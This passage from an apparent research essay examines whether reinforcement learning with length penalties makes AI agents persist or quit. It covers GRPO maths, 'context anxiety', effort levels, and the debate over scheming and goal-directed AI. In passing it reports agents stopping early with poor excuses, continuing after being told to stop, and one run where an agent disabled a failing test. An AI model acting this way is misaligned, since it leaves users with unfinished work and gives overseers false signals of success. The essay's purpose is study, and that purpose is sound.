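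The copies in control had earned reward by accepting a charge and then did better at something new, as learned industriousness would predict, but they also learned faster when the new game rewarded an answer that carried no charge. In a second experiment, Schulz removed the charge altogether and gave both copies of each pair the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards. The copies whose rewards followed their answers again learned a new task faster, by 8.67 points, in all 16 pairs. Since this experiment had no charge, willingness to accept one can't explain the advantage.

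To test a model for learned industriousness, an experimenter would keep the charge but vary which answers earned rewards. Two copies of the model could earn the same number of rewards, one for answers with a high charge and the other for answers with a low charge. Each copy would then choose, in an unfamiliar task, between a large reward with a charge and a small reward without one. If the copy rewarded for high-charge answers chose the large reward more often, the experimenter would still have to check that it had not simply learned to expect larger rewards from high-charge answers.

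## How length penalties create a cost

A developer who wants shorter episodes can subtract a little from the reward for every token the model writes:

reward = success − *c* × tokens.

The reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty of *c* per token. If *c* is 0.00001, a bug fix that took 10,000 tokens gets 0.9 and one that took 40,000 gets 0.6, so training makes the shorter one more likely. The penalty applies to failures too. An agent that fails after 40,000 tokens gets −0.4, while one that gives up after 1,000 gets −0.01. This second effect is more directly relevant to tenacity, but not all length penalties have it.

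### Four ways to penalise length

The formula above applies the same per-token penalty to every problem. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Adaptive Length Penalty, which multiplies the per-token penalty by the share of runs that solved the problem, so the penalty is heaviest on easy problems. If no run solved the problem, the multiplier is 1/*K* rather than zero, where *K* is the number of runs. With 16 runs, each token would then get a sixteenth of the full penalty.

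A discount multiplies the reward for success by a number γ, slightly below 1, once for every token. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the discount only to reasoning tokens. If γ is 0.9999, a model with a 90 per cent chance of being right should use up to about 1,050 more tokens to become certain, since 0.9999¹⁰⁵⁰ is about 0.9. A hard limit is simpler and gives zero reward to any run that exceeds a fixed number of tokens.

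| Method | Reward for success after *n* tokens | Reward for failure after *n* tokens | Does failing sooner pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | 1 − *cn* | −*cn* | Yes |
| Adaptive Length Penalty | 1 − *cn* × solve rate | −*cn* × solve rate, or −*cn*/*K* if no run succeeded | Yes, though the price is lower on hard problems |
| Discount | γⁿ | 0 | No |
| Hard limit | 1 up to the limit, 0 beyond it | 0 | No |

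Ayoub and colleagues describe a discount as equivalent to a small penalty per step. The two are close when the model nearly always succeeds. They differ on a task that may be impossible, because under a discount a failed attempt earns zero however long it lasted.

Some developers deliberately exempt failed runs from length penalties. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, penalises length only in completed, successful runs, so failed exploration receives no extra penalty. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) penalises a long success only if at least a quarter of the runs in its group earned the same top reward, which also protects rare successes on difficult problems.

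### How a tiny price can have a large effect

GRPO calculates a run's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the run's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight runs in a group fail, four after 10,000 tokens and four after 40,000. If the per-token penalty *c* is 0.00001, their rewards are −0.1 and −0.4. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the short failures get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. If *c* were a thousand times smaller, the advantages would be the same, because the differences in reward and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

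Without a penalty, this group would have had no effect on the weights, but even a very small penalty makes it train the model to fail sooner, at full strength. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which would eventually weaken this effect if the penalty kept shrinking. In groups with both successes and failures, a small penalty has little effect because the difference in reward between success and failure is much larger.

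This probably explains how Xiang and colleagues' penalty could work despite being so small. They set its coefficient at 10⁻⁷ per token, so a run of 10,000 tokens on a problem the model always solves loses only 0.001 of reward. But when all the runs are correct, their rewards differ only because of length. The same cancellation also weakens the protection for hard problems, because if every run fails, dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 1/*K* as well as the 10⁻⁷.

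*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents over long episodes, warns that under a length penalty, an agent that exits after two turns can score better than one that makes an honest attempt over a hundred turns and fails. Its main training run had no length penalty and gave −1 to episodes that ended with a malformed tool call, so they scored worse than ordinary failures. *FrogNano* applies a length penalty but avoids the problem by first discarding groups in which every episode got the same result.

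### Effects on length and accuracy

In maths, the adaptive penalty and the discount both made answers much shorter with little loss of accuracy. The result for the adaptive penalty compares DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, before and after the extra training. The result for the discount compares two versions of a model, one trained with the discount and one without.

| Method, model and test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Tokens without | Tokens with |
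|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, DeepScaleR-1.5B, MATH-500 | 81% | 80% | 2,326 | 646 |
| Adaptive, DeepScaleR-1.5B, AIME | 22% | 24% | 3,906 | 2,254 |
| Discount, Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Discount, Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51% | 61% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Discount, Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

The reported results make the adaptive penalty look somewhat better than it is. Xiang and colleagues cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens in these tests, and the original model averaged 3,906 on AIME, a set of competition problems, so its answers must often have been cut off. Ayoub and colleagues reported the discount that gave the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. Stronger discounts shortened answers further but could make them less accurate.

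The content of the answers also changed. Xiang and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "actually", which often mark the point where a model abandons one approach and tries another. These words fell from 34.9 to 13.3 per answer, a steeper drop than in answer length, which fell by about half. Words that mark exploration, such as "suppose", fell from 82.9 to 43.2, about in line with length. A model that backtracks less in maths might also make fewer fresh attempts as an agent, but Xiang and colleagues did not give the model tools or a task that could fail partway.

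With a hard limit, the outcome depended on the rest of the training method. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *DLER* that nearly half of the problems early in training produced no reward, mainly because every answer ran past the limit. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy on a set of hard maths problems kept falling. When they changed how the algorithm scaled rewards, let it raise the probability of unlikely words more, and dropped problems on which every answer scored the same, answers became over 70 per cent shorter and accuracy recovered. Without the last of these changes, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the reward allowed up to 4,000.

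Penalties seem to do more harm in agents, where a longer run often gathers more information. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) tested one on BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of difficult search questions. The average number of turns fell from 5.41 to 4.66, and success fell from 29.5 to 22.6 per cent. In *Beyond the Verdict*, a penalty applied throughout training cut the median from 10 turns to 7, while success fell only from 62.3 to 59.1 per cent. In *ProCredit* (2026), discounting made agents use fewer turns. The losses were concentrated on medium and hard tasks, since easy tasks had few turns to cut.

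The size of the penalty also matters. In *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026), a penalty of 0.02 per unit of length shortened searches without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but a penalty of 0.05 made the model worse. Adapting the penalty to each problem isn't always better. *The Halt Vector* (2026) compared a single penalty for all problems with several budgets tailored to each problem. The single penalty gave the highest accuracy, though it shortened reasoning by only 5.9 per cent.

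### When a cost makes stopping worthwhile

The calculation used earlier for an agent that learns from its failures can also show when a cost should make it stop. A task is solvable with probability *s* = 0.95, and each attempt at a solvable task works with probability *p* = 0.2. After *n* failures, the next attempt works with probability

*p* × P(solvable | *n* failures).

If success is worth 1, an attempt is worth making as long as its probability of success exceeds its cost. That probability falls with every failure, so if the next attempt isn't worth its cost, no later one will be. The agent therefore only has to look one attempt ahead.

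| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.172 |
| 10 | 0.134 |
| 13 | 0.102 |
| 14 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.036 |
| 23 | 0.0202 |
| 24 | 0.0165 |

With a penalty of 0.10 per attempt, the agent stops after 14 failures, and with a penalty of 0.02 it stops after 24. If an attempt takes 5,000 tokens, these correspond to penalties of 0.00002 and 0.000004 per token. With no penalty, the next attempt is always worth making because its chance of success never quite reaches zero, so the agent stops only when it reaches an external limit.

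A larger length penalty makes the agent stop sooner, which saves effort on impossible tasks but also makes it abandon more tasks it could have solved. If it stops after 14 failures, the agent gives up on 4.4 per cent of solvable tasks (0.8¹⁴), compared with 0.5 per cent if it stops after 24.

With a discount, the agent should behave as it does at zero cost, because a success after many failures earns less than an early one but still more than the zero it gets for stopping. The same is true of a penalty on successful runs alone, if it never cancels the whole reward. Two developers could therefore both report penalising length when only one had given the agent a reason to give up. However, if the agent can stop with an answer that might be right, a discount can favour guessing early over working longer.

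A cost also complicates the resemblance between this calculation and the partial-reinforcement extinction effect, because lower expectations make the agent more persistent only up to a point, beyond which it does not attempt the task. At a cost of 0.10, the agent stops after 3 failures if *p* is 0.9, after 7 if it is 0.5 and after 14 if it is 0.2. If *p* is 0.1, it never starts, because the first attempt has only a 9.5 per cent chance of working.

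A trained model could instead learn a cruder rule, such as stopping once its context contains many errors, and apply it to tasks where another attempt would be worthwhile.

### Less visible pressures on length

Length can affect reward even when the developer sets no length penalty. Every model has a limited context, and an agent that fills it before finishing usually gets no reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains search agents, lists running out of context among the main causes of unstable training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) proposes that an 8,192-token cap acted as a hidden length penalty in its experiments. Runs that hit the cap almost never contained an answer that could earn reward, and the agents learned to write less even though the reward function had no length term.

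They shortened their output more when partly correct answers got some credit. Only about 1 per cent of runs were then still hitting the cap at the end of training, compared with between 9.7 and 35.6 per cent when only an exact match counted. Under exact-match scoring, a finished but wrong answer scored zero, the same as an unfinished one, so there was less to gain by finishing. This fits the idea of a hidden penalty, but the evidence is correlations in training logs, and the paper offers the explanation as a hypothesis.

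Developers can also soften the penalty for hitting a limit. *FrogNano* gives half the normal reward to an agent that solved its task but hit a limit on tokens, turns or time. Losing half the reward for going one step over is still a large penalty, so an agent near a limit has good reason to finish while it can.

The formula that turns rewards into changes of the weights can favour certain lengths as well, because the original GRPO divides each run's contribution by its number of tokens. Take a successful run with an advantage of +1.73 and a failed one with −0.58:

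- in a run of 1,000 tokens, each token gets +0.00173 after success or −0.00058 after failure;
- in a run of 10,000 tokens, each gets +0.000173 or −0.000058.

Training therefore reinforces each token of a short success more than each token of a long one, and discourages each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one. This pushes the model towards short responses when it succeeds and long ones when it fails. A uniform length penalty does nearly the opposite, since it makes a long failure the worst result. The formula determines the direction of this bias but not its size in practice, and versions that don't divide by length don't have it.

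Some training rewards encourage effort. *LexiHorizon* adds a limited bonus for tool calls, but only to runs whose answers earned some reward, because it found that rewarding answers alone gave successful agents little reason to keep searching. Other rewards penalise only certain kinds of length. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalises a coding agent for long responses within a single turn, which leaves it fairly free to take more turns. It separately penalises commands that produce errors. Determining whether training pushed an agent toward more or less effort requires all of these details, which companies rarely publish for their commercial models.

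### Agents that stop too soon

If training can penalize persistence, some agents should give up before they need to, and there is good evidence that some do. The clearest early account is Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), which describes adapting its coding agent, Devin, to a new Anthropic model. When the model estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety", a term that describes the model's behavior and need not imply that it felt anything.

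Anthropic reports the same behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its engineers first tried compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so the agent can continue. This wasn't enough, and they had to start a new agent with an empty context and give it notes on the work so far. The behaviour largely disappeared with the next model they used, Claude Opus 4.5, and they stopped using these resets.

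Other people who used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in 2026 still saw early stopping on large, difficult tasks. Some described agents that checked the stopping condition, found it unmet, and stopped anyway with a poor excuse. Others reported that the same models carried on when they should have stopped. One user told Opus 4.6 that they were busy and said goodbye, and the model took this as permission to carry on with the work it had proposed. These anecdotes don't show how common either behaviour is, but they make it unlikely that these models have one general level of persistence.

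Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured context anxiety more systematically in *Lost in Context*. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which involve moving a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the longest needed at least 4,095. Every solution was short enough for the models to write out. Other language models then checked the reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete.

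Giving up on these grounds accounted for 73.4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3 per cent of DeepSeek R1's, but only 10.7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, answers that expressed such doubts were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct. When they were correct, they were 54 per cent longer.

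Igbinedion and colleagues think the models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. Models that expressed doubts overestimated their token use by about 24 per cent, and the others underestimated it by 19 per cent. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the model had finished. A model that had just declared a puzzle too long might give a high estimate to match, so the results don't establish that the overestimate came first.

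Further training on correct solutions without expressions of doubt also changed the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks. On puzzles with five disks, the share of answers with signs of doubt fell from 28 to 12 per cent and accuracy rose from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent. A copy trained on all correct solutions, including those with doubts, scored only 46.7 per cent. Each accuracy figure seems to rest on about 30 puzzles, so the rise in accuracy could be chance, but the gap between the two trained copies is too large for that.

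### Did length penalties cause it?

None of these reports compared models trained with and without a length penalty, so they don't establish what caused the early stopping. Penalties are a plausible cause, because a developer may set one that suits tasks of an hour or less, and the model may then behave the same way on a task that needs a week, where further progress is slow and harder to measure. The experiments on search agents show that penalties can shorten runs and reduce success. But those experiments used small research models on tasks much like their training tasks, so they are weak evidence about why a particular commercial model stops early.

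Context limits are another possible explanation, and they fit Claude Sonnet 4.5 better. Cognition found that the problem went away when it enabled a context of one million tokens but used only 200,000 of them. The model behaved as if it had room to spare, although its usable context had not grown. A uniform penalty would have reduced the reward by the same amount per token whatever the context size, so it does not obviously explain this change. An agent that had often lost its reward by running out of room could have learned to hurry near the limit. However, this was a practical fix, not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic has not explained why the later model behaved differently.

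Early stopping might also come from ordinary mistakes. A wrong decision to stop ends the episode, while the agent can correct a wrong decision to continue at the next step. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping at each of 100 steps, it will stop early in 63 per cent of episodes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), which would look like a strong tendency to quit. But random mistakes don't explain why agents sometimes stop after clear instructions to continue, or why stopping clusters near the end of the context.

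When several agents share notes, one may write that the project is finished, and the rest may accept this. Training to prevent endless loops could also have taught models to leave any situation that looks repetitive. If training checked only part of each task, a model could have earned full reward for doing only that part.

A fair test of length penalties would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with a uniform length penalty for only one copy. The test tasks should be longer than any in training and leave plenty of room in the context. If the penalised copy stopped sooner when another attempt was still likely to succeed, the penalty would be the cause. A third copy, penalised for length only on successful runs, would show whether penalising failed runs matters.

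### More effort on tasks already solved

Many companies now let users choose how much effort a model puts in, from low to "max", without changing its weights. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared these levels in eight models. To see whether the models adjusted their effort to the task, they looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every level, so the extra effort could not have added any successes.

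The models still cost more to run at higher effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest, and the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Across all the models and tests, the highest effort level cost at most 42 times as much as the lowest. Part of the increase came from agents planning and running more checks on their work, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed.

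Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works more like a multiplier than an upper limit. Hu and Wang found a different pattern in two smaller models, which wrote about as much on arithmetic at high effort as at low. The tasks were very different, and an agent working on real software can seldom confirm that it has finished, so it can always find more to check.

Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Penalising only the length of each response might also raise the cost, if the agent writes less at each step but takes many more steps.

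Agents also failed at the highest effort level on some tasks they had solved at lower levels. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. But each agent attempted each task only once at each level, and in repeated runs on another test, such reversals happened about as often as expected by chance.

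A company could train these effort levels by penalizing each token less at higher effort, though the results would look much the same under another method. The same weights can produce different degrees of persistence depending on the level the user chooses, so an agent's persistence measured at one level is not a fixed trait of the model.

### How a penalty differs from fatigue

Pecking tires a pigeon whether or not anyone is training it, but a length penalty applies only during training, when the model's weights are being adjusted. After release, an agent receives no penalty for writing another token, and it does not tire over repeated attempts.

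After training, only the habit that the penalty produced remains. An agent trained with a penalty of 0.10 per attempt may stop after about 14 failures even when the operator would pay for 50. If the price of electricity doubles, the agent will not stop any sooner, whereas a rat will press less if the lever becomes heavier. The operator can describe the new price in the agent's context or choose a lower effort level, but this works only to the extent that training has taught the model to respond to these signals.

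## What remains of the argument from trained persistence

The argument from trained persistence has three premises: (1) training rewards agents for succeeding after repeated failure, (2) animals with such histories persist when reward stops, and (3) agents resemble animals in the relevant respects. The differences between agents and animals weaken different parts of the argument.

Frozen weights count against premise 3. The partial-reinforcement extinction effect concerns how slowly behaviour declines, and a frozen agent's behaviour doesn't decline from one episode to the next. Something similar could still happen within an episode, but the text in an agent's context can also make it slow down or carry on, regardless of its reward history.

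The lack of a penalty for effort also weakens premise 3, but only the part that relies on learned industriousness, which requires an aversion to effort that reward can reduce. Adding a length penalty weakens premise 1 instead, because a penalty that applies to failed episodes can reward an agent for giving up.

Whole-episode reward mainly weakens premise 1. It reinforces retries in successful episodes but discourages them in failed ones, and the net effect can be to discourage retrying. It weakens premise 3 less, since a pigeon on a fixed ratio of ten also gets one reward for ten responses.

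None of these differences affects premise 2, which is about animals. They don't refute the conclusion either, because trained agents could be tenacious for reasons unrelated to extinction learning in animals.

### The argument without animals

A version that relies only on how training works has four steps:

1. Training raises the probability of what a model did in episodes that scored well.
2. On hard tasks, those episodes include continuing after failed attempts.
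3. So training makes the model more likely to continue after failure on similar tasks.
4. This tendency carries over to other tasks, including impossible ones.

Step 1 nearly describes the algorithm, but the algorithm needs enough successes to learn from. In their text game, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could use the number of groups in which the model switched tools in time and won in at least one episode to predict whether it would learn to switch. The chance of learning was 10% when 10 such groups were expected over a training run, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

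The same reasoning applies to late successes. Suppose 2 per cent of episodes succeed after three or more failures. A group of eight then contains such a success about 15 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁸), so it takes about 235 groups to get 35 that contain one. The threshold of 35 is specific to that game and training method, but a long enough training run could reinforce even a rare kind of success.

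Step 2 has some direct support. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) classified the successful runs of four small agents on command-line tasks and found that in 74 to 78 per cent of those runs, something went wrong and the agent recovered. But recovery isn't always necessary. *Beyond Resolution Rates* mentions one agent that solved 78 per cent of its tasks while hardly checking its work.

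It is less clear whether successful episodes contain more persistence than failed ones, which is what matters when training compares the two. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that each of its 19 agents took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, but that when different agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took more steps. The first comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, and the second mixes weak and strong agents. GRPO compares episodes of one model on one task, so neither result settles what it would reinforce.

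However, step 3 doesn't require successful episodes to be longer. If stopping gets no reward and another attempt sometimes works, training on average favours another attempt. The step fails if training also rewards sensible stopping or penalises length enough.

### Does the tendency carry over?

Step 4 is the least certain, though some learned responses to failure do spread. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' game, nine test rules each paired an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 training runs, 53 taught the model to switch tools on all nine rules, 138 on none of them, and only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching tools on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points.

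The model had learned something general about failure, but only in an environment where all the obstacles worked the same way, so a habit learned on one was useful on the rest. A model that learns to keep debugging Python may not be as persistent when booking a flight.

A model can also carry over the length of its training episodes. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 3,100 short demonstrations of single skills, such as filtering a list with a slider. The model became 24.9 percentage points better at single skills on websites it had not seen, but it also inherited the demonstrations' short horizon, and the gains did not directly carry over to full tasks. Adding a planner that gave the model one short job at a time raised success on full tasks by 19.4 points. This suggests that training on long struggles might also have lasting effects,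 but it doesn't show that it would.

Dang and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate records of another model's work at a terminal, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Between the shortest and longest cutoffs, successful runs rose from 78 to 110, and those in which the agent recovered from a failure rose from 61 to 83. The share of successes involving recovery therefore fell slightly, from 78 to 75 per cent, although Dang and colleagues describe a progression from too little persistence to too much.

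The evidence offered for too much persistence is that successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction with the longest cut and 10.8 with the 12,000-token cut. These averages leave out failed runs, so they don't show how long either copy continued on tasks it could not solve. The copies also learned by imitation, without rewards.

The best evidence about impossible tasks comes from maths. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable problems by more than 80 per cent. Making 10 per cent of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the models' tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Here, a tendency to attempt an answer carried over to problems with no solution, although inventing an answer is not the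 same as trying again after failure.

A model trained only on solvable tasks would persist on an impossible one whether it had a blind habit of retrying or had correctly learned the odds of its training tasks. In the earlier formula for the probability that a task is solvable, such training corresponds to *s* = 1, and the probability stays at 1 however many attempts fail. If a tenth of the training tasks were impossible, *s* would be 0.9, and with *p* at 0.5 the probability would fall to 22 per cent after five failures.

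Step 4 is therefore plausible if training consists almost entirely of solvable tasks and never rewards stopping, but much less plausible if developers include impossible tasks and reward the model for recognising them.

### Does tenacity show that a system has goals?

Persistence after failure on many kinds of task might be evidence that a model is goal-directed. This matters in the debate over scheming, which means performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. But the estimate assumes that the model is already goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than a human, so evidence that it is goal-directed would not raise the estimate.

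One of Carlsmith's arguments is that a very wide range of goals could lead a model to scheme and so earn high reward, while a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do as well. Other things being equal, training should then be more likely to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on everything else. A network can learn four-digit addition from 992 examples. A huge number of functions fit those examples, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to other sums, yet the network generalises. One reply in the comments is that a proper count gives simpler functions more weight, and so also predicts generalisation. The dispute has continued, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) sets out the reasoning again.

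Belrose and Pope also disagree with some of their opponents about what a goal is. They use "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental to explaining behaviour, and that a model's behaviour follows from a definite internal goal. In one simple version, which Carlsmith attributes to some analyses of schemers, the model has a "goal slot" and separate machinery that pursues whatever the slot contains. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that a model learns many habits suited to different situations, and that its "goal" is a summary of the resulting pattern. Belrose later explained that their case against counting doesn't depend on this view, because it is enough to reject the assumption that all the possibilities are equally likely.

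Realists and reductionists would both predict that a tenacious coding agent will write an eleventh fix after ten have failed. A realist can say that it does so because it has the goal of repairing the program. A reductionist can say that training strengthened a habit of writing fixes after error messages, and that "it wants to repair the program" is a convenient description of the habit.

Even if the agent has a goal, its retries may not reveal which one. Belrose and Pope discuss Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. If the black dots around a frog are usually flies, its snapping doesn't show whether it is trying to catch flies or black dots. A coding agent that keeps editing and testing could likewise be after a working program, a passing test or an end to the error messages. In the sqlparse run, the agent disabled the failing test, which fits the goal of a passing test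 better than that of a working program. Disabling the test could also have been a habit learned from training tasks that scored only the tests.

A model may repeat a failed command without pursuing any goal, simply by copying it from its context. The instruction Gumaan tested did not stop small models from repeating calls, but it raised their task success by 17 percentage points. With only 24 tasks, the 95 per cent interval ran from 4 to 33 points. Gumaan suggests that the instruction may have made the models more careful, or less willing to abandon a task early. If the second explanation is right, a model can become more persistent at a task without repeating itself more.

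*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) defines wanting in a "behaviorist sense", without making claims about a system's internal states. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People might say that a blender wanted to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. Soares argues that long tasks in an unpredictable world require this kind of behaviour, so AIs that become good at them will want things, though not necessarily what their developers intended.

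Tenacity isn't enough for wanting in this sense, and it is a poor measure of it. An agent that sends the same refused command ten times is tenacious but doesn't get around the obstacle. An agent that asks an administrator for access after one refusal makes fewer attempts but is more likely to get the program repaired.

A reviewer of the post agreed that success on long tasks and wanting go together, but listed several ways this might not lead to disaster. An AI might also want to act with integrity, and that could outweigh its wish to finish the task. Its wants might not extend to dangerous new situations, or people might choose not to build AIs that carry out long tasks alone. Another objection is that a model that works around obstacles to reach X when asked for X may do the same for Y when asked for Y, in which case its persistence depends on the instruction and isn't evidence of a lasting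 goal of its own. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence as one of several abilities that long tasks require, without referring to goals.

Changing the outcome is more informative than counting attempts. Suppose a message tells the agent, halfway through, that a colleague has already repaired the program. An agent pursuing a working program should check this and stop, while one that only had a habit of writing fixes would continue. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* reports similar experiments, in which the task was replaced. Reinforcement learning made agents persist with the old task and lowered the model's attention to the task description. Training that contrasted different tasks lessened both effects. This looks more like habit than pursuit of the stated task, but a realist could still say that the agent had the old task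 as its goal and never adopted the new one.

### Two readings of the missing extinction

The absence of extinction in frozen models can seem reassuring because a reset ends each pursuit. An agent that fails to get into a locked folder on Monday won't look for another way in on Tuesday unless someone assigns the task again or the agent's notes carry it over.

Trained persistence can also seem worrying because repeated failure during deployment never weakens it. At the rate Chen and colleagues found, runs that reach the step limit would use about 26,800 steps in 1,000 blocked episodes, and about as many in the next 1,000.

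Both readings are correct, but one concerns a particular pursuit and the other a general disposition. The disposition matters more for wasted computing, because the waste adds up over episodes. The reset does protect against harm that takes a long series of connected steps, but only if it comes before the agent has finished, so it protects less as episodes get longer.

A notes file can undermine both readings. If agents are given one so that they learn when to stop, it may lead the next agent to give up sooner, but it may also help that agent continue by listing ways in that nobody has tried yet.

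A reset would be less effective against the goals that Carlsmith worries about, which extend beyond a single episode. If training had put such a goal into the weights, every new episode would start with it. The reset would remove only the plans and information that the agent had accumulated during the episode. In ordinary debugging, a reset also removes the task, because the task comes from the prompt.

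### A test with two copies

Without the animal comparison, the argument predicts that an agent's persistence depends on how early in an episode its successes came during training. To test this, an experimenter could run the two-copy comparison suggested earlier on a single set of puzzles, using software that controls which attempt can succeed. The early-success copy can win only on its first attempt, and the late-success copy only on its fourth. The software makes 40 per cent of episodes impossible to win for both copies, and training continues until each succeeds in about 60 per cent of episodes.

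The experimenter then freezes both copies and gives them impossible tasks of an unfamiliar kind, with a clean context, a generous step limit and a clear way to stop. The main measure is the number of attempts before stopping. The experimenter counts exact repeats separately.

Even a modest difference in how often copies continue after a failure would be easy to see. A copy that continues after 70 per cent of failures averages 3.3 attempts and reaches a twentieth attempt in 0.1 per cent of episodes (0.7¹⁹). A copy that continues after 90 per cent of failures averages 10 attempts and reaches a twentieth in 13.5 per cent of episodes.

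| Explanation of persistence | Attempts on impossible tasks | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A general habit of continuing, reinforced by late success | More by the late-success copy, often well beyond four | The gap remains when the prompt says that a correct solution works first time |
| Inference from the odds in training | More by the late-success copy, but seldom many more than four | The same prompt closes most of the gap |
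| Copying from the context | About the same for both | Exact repeats fall when a summary replaces the failed attempts |
| Instructions and software | About the same for both | Changing them affects both copies equally |
| Extinction as in animals | More by the late-success copy | Both copies stop sooner over repeated episodes, which frozen weights rule out |

The test wouldn't settle the dispute about goals. If the late-success copy persisted longer, a realist could say that both copies had the same goal but different expectations about a fourth attempt, and a reductionist could say that they had learned different habits.

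Both copies would need identical instructions, because wording can have a large effect. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B in six conditions, with 50 episodes in each. The model abandoned the task in 4 of the 50 episodes under some conditions and 18 under another, a difference the paper attributes to first-person wording.

The software should also not encourage the agent to continue. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which studies rule-breaking by persistent agents, creates persistence by telling the agent to see the task through and sending it back to work up to six times if it stops early. Attempts counted under those conditions would partly measure the effect of the software's encouragement.

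Several searches of recent preprints turned up no published test of exactly this kind, though one may exist. Schulz's yoked pairs are the closest design, but Schulz measured how fast the copies learned, not how long they persisted. Dang and colleagues did not match their copies for success or give them impossible tasks, and the game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had no impossible tasks either.

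Schulz's second experiment suggests a stricter version of the test above. In that test, the late-success copy gets more practice at making a fourth attempt, so it might persist because of the practice and not the reward. An experimenter could instead train both copies on the same prewritten episodes, half with early successes and half with late ones. One copy would be rewarded only for early successes and the other only for late ones, an equal number of times. If the copy rewarded for late successes still made more attempts, the difference would have to come from the rewards. A third copy, trained without rewards, would show whether rewarding late success had increased persistence or rewarding early success had reduced it.
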